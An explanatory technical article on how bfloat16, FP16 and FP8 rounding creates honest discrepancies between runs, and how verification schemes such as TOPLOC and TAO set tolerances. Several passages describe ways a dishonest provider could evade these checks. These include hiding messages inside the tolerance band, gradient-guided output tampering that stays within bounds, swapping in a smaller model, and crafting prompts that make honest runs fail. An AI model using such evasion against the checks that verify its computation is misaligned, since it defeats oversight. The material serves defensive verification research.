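# How low-precision number formats and stochastic rounding change the differences between honest runs of a neural network

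## Number formats, rounding and checking a computation by running it again

A neural network is mostly a long series of matrix multiplications. Training adjusts the numbers in the matrices, called weights, until the network performs well, and inference runs the trained network on new inputs. Both take so much computing that many organisations pay a provider with more hardware to do the work. The customer then has to trust that the provider trained on the agreed data or ran the agreed model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) raises the same problem for agreements between rival states, where one side may have to show the other what its data centres have been computing.

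Re-execution is the most direct check. The provider declares an input, a program and a result, and a verifier runs the same program on the same input on its own hardware and compares the results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes how to do this for a whole training run. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, computes a short fingerprint (a hash) of each saved copy, and combines the hashes into a tree with a single hash at its root. An auditor repeats the training and builds a tree the same way. If the roots match, the trainer passes. If they differ, the auditor searches down the tree to find the first interval where the two runs differ, and a judge recomputes only that interval to decide who is wrong.

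This procedure works only if honest parties get identical weights, because changing a single bit changes the hash. Two honest runs on different chips or software rarely match in every bit. Srivastava and colleagues fixed the software version, the random seed and the library's deterministic settings, but training runs still diverged on three types of NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU). The honest discrepancy is the numerical difference between two runs of the same declared computation when neither party has cheated. Its size depends on how the hardware stores and rounds numbers.

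### Why two honest runs differ

Computers store real numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a significand that holds the leading digits. The significand has a fixed number of bits, so after an addition the chip usually has to round the result to a number it can store. The order of the additions can therefore change the result, which means floating-point addition is not associative. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in FP16, a 16-bit format, with the numbers 65504, −65504 and 1. Adding the first two gives exactly 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. Starting with −65504 + 1 gives −65503, which FP16 cannot store because its numbers are 32 apart at that size. The sum rounds back to −65504, and adding 65504 gives 0.

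Real chips differ in the same way. Badash and colleagues computed the dot product of (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) in FP16. The exact result is 0.002. An NVIDIA A100 returned 0.0020 and an L40S returned 0. The researchers also report that the matrix units in the two chip generations have the same internal structure, so the difference may come from the order in which the software added the terms.

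Hardware and software each determine part of that order. Cankaya explains that a tensor core, the unit of an NVIDIA GPU that multiplies small tiles of a matrix, always adds its products in the same built-in order. On the A100, with inputs in the 16-bit format bfloat16, each step sums eight products together with the running total. The software cuts large matrices into tiles and combines the partial sums in a way that depends on the library version, the data type and the shapes of the matrices.

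Random timing between parallel threads causes almost none of the differences between runs in language-model inference, though many people blame it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one GPU repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got identical bits every time. The post attributes the differences to batch size, the number of requests a server handles together, which changes the matrix shapes and therefore the order of addition. In its example, multiplying one row of a matrix alone and then as part of the full matrix gave results up to 1,669 apart. That example is extreme because its terms nearly cancel. Their magnitudes add up to about two billion, while the results stay under two million.

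Cankaya also found that outputs matched in every bit when the chip model, software, number format, parallel set-up and batch size were the same, even between A100 cards from two cloud companies. The exceptions came from a few GPU programs for integer-compressed models, which let threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

### The formats and their rounding errors

The spacing of a format is the gap between neighbouring representable numbers near a given value. It doubles at every power of two. For example, bfloat16 numbers are 0.0078 apart between 1 and 2, and 0.0156 apart between 2 and 4. Rounding to nearest, the default rule, picks the closest representable number. The unit roundoff, u, is the largest relative error that one such rounding can introduce. For a format with p significand bits, u = 2^−p. Hardware stores only p − 1 of those bits, because the leading bit of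 an ordinary ("normal") number is always 1.

| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Largest value | Smallest normal value | Unit roundoff u | Spacing just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^−38 | 2^−24 (0.00000006) | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.000061 | 2^−11 (0.00049) | 0.00098 |
| bfloat16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^−38 | 2^−8 (0.0039) | 0.0078 |
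| FP8 E4M3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.0156 | 2^−4 (0.0625) | 0.125 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.000061 | 2^−3 (0.125) | 0.25 |
| FP4 E2M1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2^−2 (0.25) | 0.5 |

The unit roundoffs come from *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026), and the ranges of the 8-bit and 4-bit formats come from an industry standard, *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023). FP16 and bfloat16 both use 16 bits, but bfloat16 keeps the wide range of FP32 and has only about three significant decimal digits, against four for FP16, according to *Half precision arithmetic fp16 versus bfloat16* (2018). E2M1 can hold only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

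A chip that rounded to one of these formats after every addition would lose a lot of precision. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0, rounding to bfloat16 at every step. If the two small numbers are added first, the total is 1.0078. If 1.0 is added first or second, the total is 1.0, because each small number is less than half the gap between 1.0 and the next bfloat16 value and is rounded away. In FP32 both orders give the same bits.

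Matrix hardware therefore usually takes low-precision inputs, sums their products in a wider register called the accumulator, and rounds to the narrow format once at the end. Shi describes typical GPU programs as loading inputs in bfloat16, adding in FP32 and storing in bfloat16. The MX standard leaves the order of operations and the internal precision of a dot product to the chip maker, and only recommends that the result be in FP32. NVIDIA's tensor cores also cut off low bits inside the sum, whereas ordinary arithmetic would round them.

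The wide accumulator reduces the rounding error of a long sum. For a sum of n products, the classical worst-case error is roughly n × u times the sum of the products' magnitudes. If the individual rounding errors behave like independent random numbers with mean zero, the error grows only with √n × u, which Shi notes fits observed errors far better. For 4,096 products, √n × u is about 0.000004 in an FP32 accumulator and 0.25 in a bfloat16 accumulator. Multiplying by a safety factor of 5 gives a bound that holds with a probability of about 97% at this length.

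A verifier also has to know where rounding happens. Shi compared a bfloat16 normalisation routine with the standard PyTorch version, which rounds to bfloat16 at more points. For one element, a high-precision reference gave 0.00146491. The routine returned 0.00146484, while the PyTorch version returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too high. A verifier who re-ran the job with the PyTorch version would have suspected the party whose result was more accurate.

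### What the final rounding does to a small difference

Suppose two honest runs reach the values x and x + d just before the final rounding, with d positive and smaller than the spacing s of the target format. Under round-to-nearest, the two runs store different numbers exactly when a midpoint between neighbouring numbers in the format falls between x and x + d. This is called a rounding flip. The midpoints are also s apart, so if x is equally likely to lie anywhere between two of them, a flip happens with probability d/s. The stored values then differ by s, and otherwise they are identical.

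The mean absolute difference after rounding is (d/s) × s = d, the same as before. The mean square difference is (d/s) × s² = ds, so the root-mean-square difference, which gives more weight to large differences, grows from d to √(ds). Rounding to a coarser format erases most small differences and turns a few into large ones.

For values just above 1.0, d = 0.000001 is about eight FP32 spacings and a plausible gap between two long sums. With this d, about one value in 7,800 differs in bfloat16, where s = 0.0078, and the root-mean-square difference is about 0.000088. In E4M3, where s = 0.125, mismatches are 16 times rarer, at one value in 125,000, but each is 16 times larger, so the root-mean-square difference rises to about 0.00035.

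Srivastava and colleagues give two sums showing that rounding to FP16 can either remove a small difference between FP32 results or enlarge it. They first add 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two different orders in FP32. The totals differ in the last bits but are identical after rounding to FP16. They then add 10.02, 0.2 and a number close to 13.1628. The total lies almost exactly halfway between two FP16 numbers, so although the two FP32 results again differ only in the last bits, one rounds to 23.391 and the other to 23.375.

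The rule assumes that x has no preferred position relative to the midpoints. Shi discusses a similar assumption for rounding errors and finds it plausible when the inputs scramble the low-order bits, but false for structured inputs. For example, if a tensor (an array of numbers) is filled with one repeated value, either every entry flips or none does. The probability d/s is also specific to round-to-nearest. *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026) defines stochastic rounding as rounding up or down at random, with odds set by the distance to each neighbour. Under this method, the chance of a mismatch also depends on the random draws.

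In the next layer, the chip multiplies the flipped value by a whole column of weights and adds the products to many different outputs. In a layer with 4,096 outputs and weights of about 0.01, a flip of 0.0078 in one input shifts every output by about 0.000078, far more than the original difference of 0.000001. If the outputs have the same spacing as the input, each has about a 1% chance of flipping, so one flip causes about 41 new ones. The spacing cancels out of this calculation, so E4M3 also gives 41. A coarser format starts with fewer flips, but each flip causes just as many new ones.

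Yuan and colleagues ran language models in 12 set-ups (two GPU types, two GPU counts, three batch sizes). To remove random sampling, they always took the most probable next token, the word or word fragment a model emits at each step. On AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied across set-ups with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. A related model varied more in FP16 (6.00 points) than in bfloat16 (4.60). Accuracy in FP32 was nearly constant throughout. The outputs diverge where two candidate tokens are almost tied. In one bfloat16 example, the leading token had a probability of 49.75% and its rival 43.91%, but in another set-up the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, which reversed the order.

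### Tolerance, and the room it leaves

A verifier who cannot reproduce every bit has to set a tolerance, the largest discrepancy it accepts without suspecting tampering. The usual rule, borrowed from software testing, accepts an output o against a reference r if |o − r| is at most atol + rtol × |r|, where atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol the relative one. PyTorch's default rtol is 0.016 for bfloat16 and 0.0000013 for FP32. Near 1.0, the bfloat16 tolerance is about twice the gap between adjacent bfloat16 numbers.

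Flips force a verifier who judges each value separately to set a wide limit. In the worked example, the average discrepancy is one millionth, but one honest value in 7,800 is off by 0.0078, and the limit has to allow it. The same limit then applies to every other value, where it is nearly 8,000 times larger than necessary. The verifier can do better by counting how many values differ, because honest runs should disagree in only a few places.

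The error in honest runs also varies with the input. Shi simulated correct versions of one bfloat16 routine and found the smallest tolerance, used as both atol and rtol, that would pass all of them. It was 0.00625 for ordinary random inputs and 0.125 for inputs with rows close to zero. A single limit loose enough to pass every honest run on inputs with near-zero rows is therefore 20 times looser than necessary for ordinary inputs. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for verifying neural networks on untrusted hardware, instead gives each type of operation its own acceptance region.

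Accidental errors already get past loose tolerances. The test for one component of vLLM, an inference library, used atol = rtol = 0.5 and missed a wrong memory offset that corrupted outputs, although it also checked only a small part of the output. Shi searched the histories of 11 such libraries and estimates that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them.

A cheater can do more damage than a bug because a cheater can choose errors that stay within the tolerance. If a verifier accepts any bfloat16 value within one spacing of its own, three values pass, and the provider can hide about 1.6 bits in its choice among them, or about 800 bytes in a vector of 4,096 values. Cankaya lists such hidden messages among the ways to exploit the tolerance, along with unreported software changes and extra work secretly added to a batch. Training has the same weakness, and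 Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies that forged proofs of training in schemes that compare saved weights within a tolerance. Statistical checks can limit how much a cheater hides within the tolerance, but according to Cankaya they cannot prevent it entirely.

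## bfloat16 inference checked by TOPLOC

TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) is a method for checking language-model inference. It compares only the values that honest runs reproduce best, and it sets limits on a count and two averages rather than on each value. It is meant for customers of companies that run openly available models on their own hardware. Such a company could save money by quietly switching to a coarser number format, and it could also alter the weights or add hidden instructions to the prompt.

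### How the provider commits and the verifier checks

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, passes the list through a stack of layers, and turns the final list, called the last hidden state, into probabilities for the next token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models tested, the last hidden state has 4,096 entries and takes 8,192 bytes in bfloat16. Ong and colleagues calculate that saving it for every token of 100,000 queries, each 4,096 tokens long, would take 6.7 terabytes for the 70-billion-parameter version of the model.

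Every 32 new tokens, a provider using TOPLOC picks the 128 largest-magnitude entries of the last hidden state. It then computes the polynomial of degree 127 or less that passes through 128 points, with each entry's position as x and its value as y. To keep x within 16 bits, the provider replaces each position with its remainder after division by a number m, chosen so that no two positions share a remainder. The polynomial uses whole-number arithmetic on the bits of each value, so the encoding adds no rounding errors. The provider saves only the 128 coefficients and m, which take 258 bytes. A plain list of the positions and values would take 768 bytes, and the full hidden states for 32 tokens would take about 262,000.

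The verifier runs the prompt and the provider's answer through its own copy of the model in a single pass and finds its own 128 largest entries. It evaluates the provider's polynomial at each of those positions and compares the result with its own value. If a position was missing from the provider's list, the polynomial returns an arbitrary number, which will usually fail to match.

The verifier's single pass is much faster than the original inference because the verifier already has the whole answer and can process all the tokens together. A provider generating text has to read the model's weights from memory again for every new token.

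Reusing the provider's tokens also prevents a near tie between two candidate tokens from leading the runs to different texts, because the verifier never chooses a token itself. Runs that choose their own tokens often diverge. When Yuan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B the mathematics problems in the MATH500 benchmark, over 90% of the bfloat16 answers differed at some point between their 12 set-ups, against 2.2% in FP32. A verifier who compared bfloat16 texts would therefore regularly accuse honest providers.

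### The three limits

For each of the 128 positions, the verifier compares the exponents. If they match, it records the difference between the two significands, counted in units of the last stored bit. Relative to the power of two just below the value, one unit is 1/128 in bfloat16 and 2^−23 in FP32. The verifier rejects the answer if the number of differing exponents, the mean of the recorded significand differences, or their median exceeds its limit.

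| Statistic | bfloat16 limit | Worst honest bfloat16 result | FP32 limit | Worst honest FP32 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differing exponents, out of 128 | 38 | 28 | 8 | 1 |
| Mean significand difference | 10 units (7.8%) | 6.30 units (4.9%) | 256 units (0.0031%) | 180.38 units (0.0022%) |
| Median significand difference | 8 units (6.3%) | 4 units (3.1%) | 128 units (0.0015%) | 48 units (0.0006%) |

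At least 90 of the 128 exponents must match in bfloat16, and at least 120 in FP32. A few large flips can raise the mean, but the median barely changes until about half of the entries are affected.

As a percentage, the worst honest mean difference is about 2,300 times larger in bfloat16 than in FP32. The spacing between adjacent numbers is 65,536 times larger in bfloat16 than in FP32, so the worst honest difference spans about 6 spacings in bfloat16 and about 180 in FP32.

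Most of this discrepancy builds up inside the model, as flips in one layer cause more flips in the next. If a provider and a verifier both computed in FP32 and rounded only the last hidden state to bfloat16, a difference of 180 FP32 units would be about 0.003 bfloat16 units before rounding. By the flip rule, only about one entry in 360 would then differ, and the average difference would also be about 0.003 units. The worst measured mean is 6.30 units.

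Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at the errors in their own tests. The method made no mistakes in those tests, but this would be stronger evidence if they had fixed the limits before testing it on new models and hardware.

### Exact zeros and small values

According to Ong and colleagues, most errors in bfloat16 inference come from exact zeros. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. When the output nearly cancels the total, the leading digits disappear and only the rounding errors from earlier steps remain, a problem called catastrophic cancellation.

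For example, suppose the running total holds 1.0 and the next layer contributes −1.0 in one run but −0.9961, the neighbouring bfloat16 number, in the other. One run stores exactly 0 and the other stores 0.0039. The runs are no further apart than they were before the addition, but the difference is now as large as the nonzero value. The exponents are also far apart, because hardware stores an exponent code of 0 for zero and 119 for 0.0039.

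Exact zeros are common in a coarse format because its numbers are widely spaced. Two terms with opposite signs whose magnitudes agree to three digits often round to the same magnitude in bfloat16 and cancel completely, while FP32 would usually keep a small remainder. If an entry rounds to zero in both runs, the runs match there, but if it rounds to zero in only one, the difference is 100% of the nonzero value.

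This rarely affects large entries. Ong and colleagues ran 2,000 queries on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the exponents of the hidden state at the 2,048th generated token, first for the 64 largest entries and then for larger sets. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

| Entries compared per query | Values compared | Share with different exponents | Exponents at least 100 apart |
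|---|---|---|---|
| 64 largest | 128,000 | 0.8% | 0 |
| 128 largest | 256,000 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 512 largest | 1,024,000 | 2.1% | 1 |
| 2,048 largest | 4,096,000 | 2.4% | 6 |
| All 4,096 | 8,192,000 | 8.5% | 16,071 |

Of the 16,071 extreme mismatches, 16,065 are in the smaller half of the entries, where about one in seven values has a different exponent. A verifier who compared whole hidden states would have to tolerate these differences, so TOPLOC leaves out the small entries.

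Many exponent mismatches among the large entries are probably minor. In bfloat16, 1.9922 and 2.0 are neighbours but have different exponents, so a change of only one spacing counts as a mismatch if it crosses a power of two. In all but 17 of the 1,307 mismatches among the 128 largest entries, the exponents differed by exactly one.

Errors also grow as the answer gets longer. To save time, the provider stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuses them for each new one, so errors in the stored values carry over into later tokens. Across 2,000 queries, the significand differences in the 128 largest entries rose only moderately with token position.

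Ong and colleagues warn that a dishonest customer could also exploit cancellation by searching for prompts that cause many cancellations early in the computation, so that an honest provider fails the check. They have not tested a defence. They found only a small margin between FP8 and bfloat16, and suggest that for FP8 the verifier might have to predict how unstable each answer will be and set the limit accordingly.

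### Tests on different hardware and software

Ong and colleagues generated 512 tokens for each of 400 prompts with vLLM, using three models and three hardware set-ups: one A100, one RTX 4090 (a consumer graphics card) and two RTX 4090s that shared the work of each layer. They then verified the output of each set-up on all three. Across all combinations, the worst exponent count was 20 and the worst mean significand difference was 6.30, so every honest run passed.

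Using the same card for generation and verification did not help much. For output generated on an A100, the worst exponent count was 16 when an A100 checked it and 18 when a 4090 did. For output generated on a 4090, the worst counts were 16 and 20, respectively. The likely reason is that the provider generates one token at a time while the verifier processes all of them together, which changes the order of addition. Much of the tolerance is therefore needed because the verifier uses a faster single pass. A verifier could allow far less tolerance by repeating the generation token by token on a matching set-up, where Cankaya found identical bits, but the check would then take as much computation as the original inference.

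Software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size could also narrow the gap. Thinking Machines wrote such routines for bfloat16. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the routines remove the differences on a single device, but they slow matrix multiplication by about 20% and their results still depend on the type of GPU.

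Ong and colleagues tested three implementations of attention, the step in which each token draws information from earlier ones: FlashAttention 2, PyTorch's built-in version and FlexAttention. When the provider used FlashAttention 2, the exponent count reached 28 if the verifier used FlashAttention 2 or FlexAttention, and 16 if the verifier used the PyTorch version. All other pairs stayed between 12 and 18.

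Part of this count comes from the two sides selecting different entries. In the FlashAttention 2 runs, up to 25 of the 128 positions on one side's list were missing from the other's. Entries near the cut-off have almost the same magnitude, so a small difference can replace one with another. The share of such swaps falls as the list gets longer, but a longer list also includes more of the error-prone small entries.

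Cheating produced many more mismatches. When the provider ran one model and the verifier another, at least 125 of the 128 exponents differed. Hidden additions to the prompt produced fewer mismatches. An instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement gave at least 95, an instruction to avoid the topics of homelessness and poverty at least 74, and a short instruction to praise tacos at least 67. The limit of 38 lies between the highest honest count, 28, and the lowest of these, 67. Ong and colleagues expect smaller changes, such as minor edits to the prompt or slight further training of the weights, to be much harder to detect.

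The tests used at most two GPUs and 512 new tokens per answer. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, especially in bfloat16, so setups with more GPUs may need their own measurements.

### Why an FP32 verifier rejects a bfloat16 run

Ong and colleagues also let the provider and the verifier use different formats. They scaled FP32 significands down to bfloat16 units for a bfloat16 verifier, and padded each bfloat16 value with 16 zero bits for an FP32 verifier.

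| Provider | Verifier | Differing exponents | Mean significand difference | Median significand difference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | FP32 | at most 1 | at most 180.38 | at most 48 | all accepted |
| FP32 | bfloat16 | at most 14 | at most 4.38 | at most 2 | all accepted |
| bfloat16 | bfloat16 | at most 16 | at most 6.30 | at most 3 | all accepted |
| bfloat16 | FP32 | 0 or more | at least 27,892 | at least 21,683 | all rejected |

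An FP32 verifier works with limits of 256 and 128 units, and one bfloat16 spacing is 65,536 of these units. Rounding to the nearest bfloat16 number moves a value by a quarter of a spacing on average, or 16,384 units. A provider who computed everything perfectly and rounded to bfloat16 only once, at the end, would still exceed the limit of 256 on the mean by a factor of 64. At least one bfloat16 run matched all 128 exponents, so the verifier could detect it only from the significands.

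A bfloat16 verifier accepts an FP32 run because the disagreement comes mainly from the verifier's own rounding errors. When the provider uses FP32, only the verifier adds these errors, so the difference should be smaller than when both sides use bfloat16. The worst mean falls from 6.30 to 4.38 units, a ratio of 1.44. This is close to the √2 (1.41) expected from two independent errors of equal size, but there are only two worst cases to compare, so the match may be a coincidence.

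A customer who pays for FP32 inference but checks it in bfloat16 to save money cannot tell whether the provider also used bfloat16. If the customer had agreed to bfloat16, they would lose nothing if the provider used FP32 instead.

### How much more bfloat16 varies than FP16 and FP32

Two other groups measured the gap between the formats without trying to detect cheating. Yuan and colleagues let the generated texts diverge. On AIME'24, the length of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answer to the same problem had an average standard deviation across the 12 set-ups of about 9,190 tokens in bfloat16, 5,990 in FP16 and zero in FP32. On MATH500, the figures were about 2,770, 2,090 and 139 tokens.

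FP16 numbers are eight times closer together than bfloat16 numbers, but switching to FP16 reduced the variation in output length by only a third on AIME'24 and a quarter on MATH500. Finer rounding reverses fewer near ties between tokens and tends to delay the first reversal, but once two texts differ, the size of the original error no longer matters.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the tokens fixed, as TOPLOC does. It studies reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and learns from a score for each one. One program generates the answers quickly, and another recomputes the probability of every token to update the weights. Both programs use the same weights, so any difference between their probabilities is an honest discrepancy.

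Qi and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B write 32 answers to each question from two sets of competition mathematics problems. The training program then recomputed the token probabilities with the same weights. For each whole answer, they took the logarithm of the ratio between its probability during generation and its recomputed probability. This mismatch was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in bfloat16, and in bfloat16 it grew as answers got longer.

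The improvement is larger than the eightfold difference in spacing. This may be because the logarithm has a random part, which shrinks in proportion to the rounding errors, and a systematic part, which shrinks with their square. The total would then shrink by a factor between 8 and 64. Whatever the cause, a verifier gains far more from a finer format by comparing probabilities for fixed tokens than by comparing freely generated texts.

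The model was about equally accurate in every format. On AIME'24, with up to 32,000 tokens per answer, it scored 29.9% in bfloat16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in FP32. An accuracy test would not show which format a provider had used, even though the formats differ widely in how closely two runs agree.

At the start of training in VeRL, one of the two software frameworks that Qi and colleagues used, some tokens had a probability near 1 in one program and near 0 in the other. The largest gap in Oat, the other framework, was about 0.9. A verifier who limited how much each token's probability could differ would have to accept almost any difference, which is another reason to rely on counts and averages.

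The disagreement also damaged training. Qi and colleagues built a test from 1,460 problems that the model could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should approach 100% accuracy. With a standard training algorithm in bfloat16, accuracy peaked at 73% in VeRL and 84% in Oat and then collapsed. Of the bfloat16 methods that corrected for the mismatch, only one stayed stable, and it reached 95%. FP16 reached 99% without any correction.

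Qi and colleagues then changed the precision of each program separately. When training stayed in bfloat16 but the program that generated the answers switched to FP32, the run became fully stable, though generating the answers took nearly three times as long. Raising the precision on one side removes one of the two sources of error, much as an FP32 provider reduced the differences that a bfloat16 verifier measured in TOPLOC. Using FP16 on both sides gave the smallest mismatch with no loss of speed, but they warn that very large models could produce values too big for FP16.

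In runs that collapsed, the mismatch grew beforehand. The discrepancy between honest runs therefore depends on the weights as well as on the format and hardware, so limits measured on one version of a model may be wrong after further training.

Using FP32 throughout would solve most of these problems, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that it doubles both memory use and inference time compared with bfloat16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts each matrix to FP32 just before multiplying, so all the arithmetic happens in FP32. Fewer than 3.4% of MATH500 answers diverged, close to FP32's 2.2%, and memory use was 34% lower than in full FP32. A verifier using LayerCast could set limits close to those for FP32, provided that the provider agreed to use it too.

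### TOPLOC in use

Prime Intellect, where most of the TOPLOC researchers work, used the method in a reinforcement-learning run for a 32-billion-parameter model, described in *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025). Anyone could contribute GPUs to generate answers. Contributors ran the model in bfloat16 with vLLM, and their CPUs hashed the hidden states every 32 tokens while the GPUs kept working. This reduced throughput by about 1%. A trusted machine checked the answers up to 100 times faster than the contributors had generated them.

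TOPLOC cannot detect a provider that lets a small model write the text and then passes the finished text through the large model, because the hidden states really do come from the right model and the right tokens. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore checked the scores that the large model gave to the chosen tokens. When a small model had written the text, these scores fell into two clusters, one of them near zero. To stop contributors from cutting answers short, they also required the token that ends an answer to have a probability above 0.1.

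In June 2025, Prime Intellect announced TOPLOC v2 in *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), a project to generate reasoning data with models too large for one machine. Each volunteer in a group held a few layers and passed the results to the next machine. If the group's final output passes the check, TOPLOC v2 accepts every member's work. Otherwise, the verifier replays the proofs stage by stage until it finds the first faulty machine, which loses its reward.

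The new version also checks how the provider chose its tokens. A program can sample a token by adding random noise from the Gumbel distribution to each candidate's log-probability and taking the highest total. If the verifier can reproduce the noise, it can repeat the choice. Rounding still leaves some doubt when two totals are almost equal, and Prime Intellect says only that the method has a "quantifiable margin of error".

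Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (July 2025) reports a run that produced four million samples on 1,253 GPUs, from consumer cards to data-centre H200s. Checking an answer took about 25 times less compute than generating it again. The release gives a false positive rate of 0.000925%, or 37 penalties. This is exactly 37 divided by four million, so the company apparently counted every penalty as a false alarm. The release does not estimate how much cheating went undetected, and a loose limit would also have produced few false alarms.

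## TAO's tolerances recomputed for narrower accumulators

Ong and colleagues set TOPLOC's limits from the errors in their own tests. A verifier can also calculate a tolerance from the rules of rounding, and recalculate it when the number format changes. *TAO*, by Jianzhu Yao of Princeton University and colleagues, calculates tolerances this way for models that run in FP32, with a separate one for each operator (a single step of the model, such as one matrix multiplication). The formula fails for a chip that adds in bfloat16. It still works for a chip that adds in FP32 and stores the result in bfloat16, but nearly all of the tolerance then comes from the final rounding.

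### How TAO settles a dispute

The model's owner first publishes hashes of the weights, the list of operators and the tolerances. A provider runs the model and posts a hash of the result. Anyone can recompute the result within a set period, and a challenger who finds a difference above the tolerance opens a dispute. The provider splits the model into consecutive slices, and the challenger picks the first slice whose output is out of tolerance. They repeat this on the chosen slice until one operator remains, whose inputs both sides have already accepted. Yao and colleagues tested models with about 1,000 to 5,000 operators. With two-way splits, a dispute took 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger did between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of one ordinary run.

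For the last operator, the challenger checks the provider's output against a calculated bound. If any element falls outside it, the provider loses a deposit. Otherwise, a committee of independent machines recomputes the operator and votes, using a tighter tolerance based on measurements.

### The two tolerances

The calculated bound starts from the unit roundoff. Each addition multiplies the exact result by 1 + δ, where δ is at most u in size. In a sum of n terms, the first term passes through all n − 1 additions and collects n − 1 of these factors. If M is the sum of the terms' magnitudes, the error of the total is at most

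(n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) × M.

This holds only if (n − 1)u is less than 1.

The probabilistic version assumes independent errors that average zero, as the √n × u estimate does. With k = n − 1, the multiplier of M becomes exp(λ√k × u + ku²/(1 − u)) − 1, which is close to λ√k × u when that number is small. Yao and colleagues set λ to 4, so the bound holds for each element with probability at least 99.93%. For an output with 4,096 elements, that still allows an average of nearly three honest elements to exceed the bound, and one is enough to lose the dispute. This is unlikely in practice, because honest errors in the language models were far smaller than the bound.

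To get the measured tolerance, Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four GPU types (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100). They compared every operator's output between each pair of GPUs and recorded 22 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th, of the absolute and relative differences between matching elements. They kept the largest value of each percentile across all pairs and inputs and multiplied it by 3 as a safety margin. An output fails if its differences exceed the tolerance at any percentile, so a provider cannot change every element by as much as the largest honest difference.

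### Results in FP32

All the tests used FP32, fixed random seeds and the GPU libraries' deterministic settings. The deterministic settings slowed the language model Qwen3-8B by 0.3%. In the two text models, Qwen3-8B and BERT-large, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the calculated bounds. For BERT-large, 80% of operators had a mean error of at most 0.000001, while the most common bound was around 0.001. In the image model ResNet-152, the errors and bounds were both around 0.00001. The errors stayed about the same from the first operator to the last, apart from local spikes.

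Yao and colleagues then tried to cheat by slightly altering the outputs of many operators to make the model choose a particular wrong answer. They used the model's gradients to find the most effective changes within the tolerance. The target answers ranged from almost as likely as the right answer to very unlikely. The table gives the range of attack success rates across five groups of targets.

| Model | Measured tolerance | Probabilistic bound | Worst-case bound |
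|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0% | 0% | 14.6% to 58.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.6% to 2.4% | 6.4% to 12.6% |

The 2.4% is 12 successful attacks out of 500. The zeros for the measured tolerance come from 1,250 attacks per model, so a true success rate of up to about 0.2% would fit the data. The zeros also apply only to this attack method, and a better one might succeed.

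TAO raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs with a safety factor of 1, 2 or 3. The factor of 3 was therefore unnecessary on these four GPU types and would help only with chips or inputs that were not measured. It also gives a cheater more room to alter the results. Failed attacks on Qwen3-8B closed about 4% of the gap between the top token and the target with a factor of 1 and about 10% with a factor of 3.

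### A sum of 4,096 terms

The same formulas give the following bounds for a sum of 4,096 terms, as multiples of M.

| Format of the running total | Format of the stored result | Worst-case bound | Probabilistic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | FP32 | 0.00024 | 0.000015 |
| bfloat16 | bfloat16 | none | 1.9 |
| FP32 | bfloat16 | 0.0042 | 0.0039 |

With a bfloat16 accumulator, (n − 1)u is about 16, so the worst-case formula, which holds only up to 256 terms, no longer applies. The probabilistic bound is 1.9M, but the exact sum cannot exceed M in magnitude, so a provider who always returned zero would pass.

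Errors of this size can occur. Suppose a chip adds 1.0 to a bfloat16 total 4,096 times. Once the total reaches 256, the next bfloat16 number is 258, and 257 lies exactly halfway between them. Round-to-nearest rounds 257 back to 256, so the total stays there. Another honest chip that adds the terms in pairs, then adds the pairs, and so on gets exactly 4,096.

An FP32 accumulator with one final rounding to bfloat16, the usual arrangement on GPUs, removes this problem. The final rounding adds an error of at most 0.0039 times the size of the sum. If all the terms have the same sign, the sum equals M, and the final rounding accounts for 94% of the worst-case bound and over 99% of the probabilistic one.

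The accumulator matters more when terms cancel. If their signs are random, a sum of 4,096 terms is typically about M/64, and the final rounding adds an error of only 0.000061 × M. That is four times the probabilistic error of the FP32 additions but a quarter of their worst-case error.

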